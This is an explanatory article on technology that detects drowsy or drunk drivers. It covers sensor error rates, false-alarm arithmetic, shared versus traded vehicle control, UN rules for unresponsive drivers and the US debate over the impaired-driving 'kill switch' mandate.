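Cameras and steering data give indirect evidence of impairment. A drowsy driver's eyes stay closed for longer, and the car may wander in its lane between late, sharp corrections. A drunk driver may also wander, and may look around less. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, says that most camera systems on sale aim to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness, and that NHTSA knew of only one announced effort to put camera detection of alcohol impairment into production cars. In the Philadelphia crash, for example, the Ford's camera rated the drunk driver attentive.

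A driver's behaviour also does not show the cause of the impairment, since a tired parent and a driver over the alcohol limit may both drift and blink slowly. The cause matters little if the car only sounds a warning, but it matters a lot if the car reports the driver as drunk or acts on that judgement.

Breath and touch sensors are designed to measure alcohol itself. NHTSA has worked with car makers on both since 2008. The breath sensor draws in cabin air and uses infrared light to measure alcohol and carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide level shows how much the cabin air has diluted the driver's breath. If exhaled breath contains about 4 per cent carbon dioxide and the sample contains 0.4 per cent, the breath is diluted tenfold, so the sensor multiplies its alcohol reading by ten. This also multiplies any error in the reading. A drunk passenger's breath may also drift into the sample. The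 touch sensor shines near-infrared light into a fingertip and analyses the light that returns, because alcohol in the tissue absorbs some wavelengths more than others.

Devices that make a driver blow into a tube before the engine starts already work well for people convicted of drink-driving. Measuring alcohol passively, without asking the driver to do anything, is harder. According to NHTSA, no car in production can passively detect whether a driver is at or above the American blood alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, so there is no error rate from ordinary driving. NHTSA calls the current error rate near the limit unacceptably high.

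Errors concentrate near the limit because even a good sensor's readings vary randomly around the true value. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.005. The sensor would almost never read 0.08 or higher for a driver at 0.05, but it would do so about 2 per cent of the time for a driver at 0.07. Raising the threshold to 0.09 would nearly eliminate those false alarms, but the sensor would then miss almost all drivers exactly at the legal limit.

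### How many sober drivers a detector would flag

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms, because the driver is sober on nearly every trip. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year in the United States, or about one impaired trip in 1,800. The table assumes that each episode is one trip and that a detector is equally accurate for sober and drunk drivers.

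| Accuracy | Drunk trips flagged | Sober trips flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 126 million | 2.27 billion | 5 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 127 million | 227 million | 36 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 127 million | 23 million | 85 per cent |

At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the detector would be wrong about nearly two in three of the drivers it flagged, and would raise roughly one false alarm a year for each licensed driver. NHTSA gives "millions to tens of millions" of errors at this accuracy, without showing its calculation. But 0.1 per cent of 227 billion is 227 million, so NHTSA's figure fits a detector with about a tenth of the error rate. NHTSA says it knows of no technology whose makers claim anything close to 99.9 per cent.

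Checking twice would help if the errors were independent. If each check wrongly flagged one sober driver in 1,000, both would wrongly flag only one in a million, or about 227,000 trips a year. But a drunk passenger or an unusual medical condition may cause the same error in both checks, and repeating a reading from the same sensor would then achieve little. Combining a breath sensor with a camera is more promising because their errors have different causes.

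Whether this many false alarms would be acceptable depends on what the car does when it flags a driver. NHTSA puts the social cost of deaths in alcohol-related crashes at about $165 billion in 2023, which works out at roughly $1,300 per impaired trip. Using the earlier comparison of false and missed rescues, a 99.9 per cent accurate detector that stopped cars from starting would be worthwhile if each false refusal cost less than about $730. At 99 per cent accuracy, the limit is about $72. A taxi fare might be below both limits, but a missed shift could cost more than $72, and a delayed trip to hospital far more than $730. These estimates mix figures from different years and assume that a refused driver stays off the road. They do suggest that false alarms alone do not rule out a very accurate detector, at least in a car that has not yet moved. But they would be intolerable if the car stopped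 in a motorway lane whenever it flagged a driver.

### Guardian, shared control and the cliff edge

In Toyota's Guardian concept, the person drives, and the computer adjusts their steering, braking or acceleration when the car approaches the limits of safe movement. The system is intended to work without diagnosing the driver. Toyota calls the method blended envelope control, after the envelope protection in aircraft. The computer should blend its control with the driver's gradually, so that the driver does not suddenly lose or regain control. Gill Pratt, who led Toyota's research institute, argued that the technology that will eventually make self-driving cars safe can also be used in cars that people drive.

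If a driver dozed off, Guardian would hold the lane and brake for obstacles, as it would for a lapse with any other cause. The strongest objection is that the computer has to find a safe path through traffic, which is much of what makes self-driving difficult. An A330's computers can calculate the plane's stall angle from physical measurements, but no comparable measurement predicts what the van beside a car will do next. Guardian would also let a drunk driver continue for another hour while relying on a system of unknown quality to prevent a crash.

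Blending is one form of shared control. In the more common form, haptic shared control, the driver feels the computer's input as a force, as with lane-keeping assistance. Human factors researchers have debated whether shared control avoids the weaknesses of traded control, including lost awareness, fading skill, boredom and misplaced trust.

Supporters of shared control argue that it keeps the driver involved in steering throughout. A driver who feels the wheel pull the wrong way can tell at once that the computer has detected the road incorrectly. In a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing the steering recovered easily and stayed on the road, while those who had handed it over took it back too late. Supporters accept that traded control works fairly well in airliners, but pilots have training,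 a colleague, strict procedures and usually more time than a driver gets.

Opponents of shared control argue that its benefits in ordinary driving are small. On a narrow simulated road, Melman and colleagues found that drivers strayed an average of 8.7 cm from the centre of the lane when steering by hand and 7.4 cm with shared steering. An improvement of 1.3 cm is unlikely to prevent many crashes. Another experiment, on a wider road, found a larger improvement, from 23 cm to between 14 and 16 cm. Opponents also argue that shared control has some of the same problems as traded control and adds new ones, because the driver and computer can steer against each other. They ask why a designer would keep a slow and unreliable human controller involved at all, when high-speed trains and nuclear plants are designed to exclude operators from some critical actions.

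The two sides eventually agreed that traded control is better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. This is sensible for alert drivers, but it doesn't account for the driver's condition. The best evidence for shared control, the recovery before the curve, came from drivers who were awake and holding the wheel. With nobody's hands on the wheel, a typical shared system in the simulator kept the car on the road but let it wander more than a human driver did. Shared control may help prevent inattention, but it cannot keep an unconscious driver safe for long.

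Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, reject partial automation. Their "cliff-edge" principle is that designers should not automate a task until the system can do all of it with perfect reliability, and should then automate it fully. Until then, the driver should keep control and the sensors should supply information. Instead of adaptive cruise control, for example, a car could use the same radar to show how fast the gap to the vehicle in front is closing. They make an exception for narrow functions such as stability control, which need no conscious attention or act faster than a person can.

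The principle addresses the failure in the BlueCruise crashes, because a driver who controls the speed has more reason to look up than one who only supervises. The strongest objection, which Young and Stanton acknowledge, is that waiting leads to avoidable deaths. They cite modelling by Kalra and Groves in which automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that such figures may leave out the harm done when people supervise automation badly. This reply applies to partial automation but not to driverless cars, which have no supervisor on board.

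Their standard of perfect reliability is also too strict. In 2023 they expected full automation of driving to take several decades, yet Waymo's driverless cars already have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo made the jump that the principle recommends with imperfect software. Requiring automation to be "clearly safer than the driver it replaces" would preserve most of the argument without demanding perfection, which nobody can achieve. This standard is even easier to meet when the driver is impaired, as it was for Autoland.

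### Suggesting driver assistance to drowsy drivers

By contrast, Tesla began showing messages in 2025 that suggest turning on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) when a car drifts out of its lane or its driver seems drowsy. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but Tesla requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

The messages present the system as a way to stay focused. A better argument for the messages is that a drowsy driver is already on the road and may leave the lane in the next two seconds. A computer that steers well will prevent that, even if the driver supervising it is tired.

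Critics object that the message gives drivers a supervisory role when they are least fit for it. Even rested people monitor poorly, and Young and Stanton quote the psychologist Peter Hancock's view that humans are "magnificently disqualified" for stepping in when automation can no longer handle a situation. Steering by hand at least gives a tired driver something to do. A driver may also take the message as permission to keep going when they would otherwise have pulled over.

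Whether suggesting automation to drowsy drivers reduces crashes depends largely on how many would otherwise have pulled over. Suppose, using invented rates, that drowsy drivers crash on 10 of every 10,000 trips when steering by hand, 4 when supervising the automation and 1 after stopping for a rest. If every driver accepts the suggestion, it reduces crashes when fewer than two-thirds of them would otherwise have rested. If more would have rested, it increases crashes, even though the automation steers better than they do.

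The car could take over the steering temporarily, tell a drowsy driver to take the next exit and rest, and stop if the driver does not respond. The automation would then stabilise the car without relying on the driver to supervise it competently for the rest of the night.

### UN rules for a driver who does not respond

Many countries, including those of the European Union, apply vehicle regulations agreed through the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering, allows a "risk mitigation function" that steers the car for a limited time and brings it to a stop if the driver is unresponsive. The function can aim to stop the car on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its current lane. The regulation sets conditions for the function but does not require every car to have it.

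UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways and let the driver stop supervising. If the driver does not respond to the system's request to take over, the system must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which slows the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The system normally has to wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, and should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

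From 30 metres per second, the car would cover 300 metres during the ten seconds and another 113 while braking, so the automation must drive safely for more than 400 metres after requesting help. The wait gives a healthy but slow driver time to return, but the rule suits only a system that can keep driving during that time, not one that has just lost its view of the road.

Regulation No. 171 applies a similar idea to assistance systems that drivers must supervise. If the driver ignores a series of increasingly urgent warnings, the car has to stop. These rules rely on whether the driver responds. They don't require the car to find out whether the driver is drunk, asleep or ill, which it can check far less reliably.

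### The American requirement and the "kill switch"

In the United States, Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law orders NHTSA to require technology that can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects an impaired driver. The technology may monitor how the person drives, check whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both, but it must be passive and accurate. The aim is to reduce deaths from impaired driving. In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving a driver at or over the limit.

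A final rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA published an early request for information in January 2024 and received more than 18,000 comments (NHTSA, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, 2024). It had still not formally proposed a rule by 24 October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column critical of the law.

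NHTSA gives two main reasons besides accuracy. First, American law requires a test precise enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether a car will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production cars have breath sensors to try it on. Second, the agency has not decided what a car should do after it detects impairment. Refusing to start is probably effective, but stopping in a lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences".

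Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". Representative Michael Cloud told Breitbart that it "treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect" (Moran, 2026, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*). The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) replies that the law does not authorise remote shutdown, tracking, or government access to driving data.

MADD is right that the law requires the car itself to make the decision and does not call for a switch that the police can operate. But the car must be able to overrule its driver, so the nickname "kill switch" has some basis. The law does not authorise data collection, but it does not necessarily forbid car makers from collecting data either, and MADD says it is willing to work on stronger privacy protections. The most practical objection is the fear, mentioned in Hoodline's *D.C. pushes car kill switch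 plan* (2026), that a car will not move when somebody urgently needs to leave. A manual override would address this, but drunk drivers could use it too.

Supporters also overstate their case. MADD cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the law would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in effect. That is about 80 per cent of the 2023 deaths, so nearly every car on the road would need the technology, and it would have to work almost every time.

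Congress has voted in both directions this year:

- In January the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to block the rule's funding by 268 votes to 164, according to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*.
- In May Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, proposed repealing section 24220 outright.
- In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to deny money for writing the rule and let the transport secretary study the technology instead.
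- In July Representative Scott Perry introduced another repeal bill, reports McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

The committee vote did not repeal the law, and NHTSA was still required to write the rule when Fix wrote in October. Social media posts have warned that kill switches will be compulsory in 2027, but Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejects that claim. The requirement would apply only to cars built after a final standard takes effect, and NHTSA has not yet proposed one.
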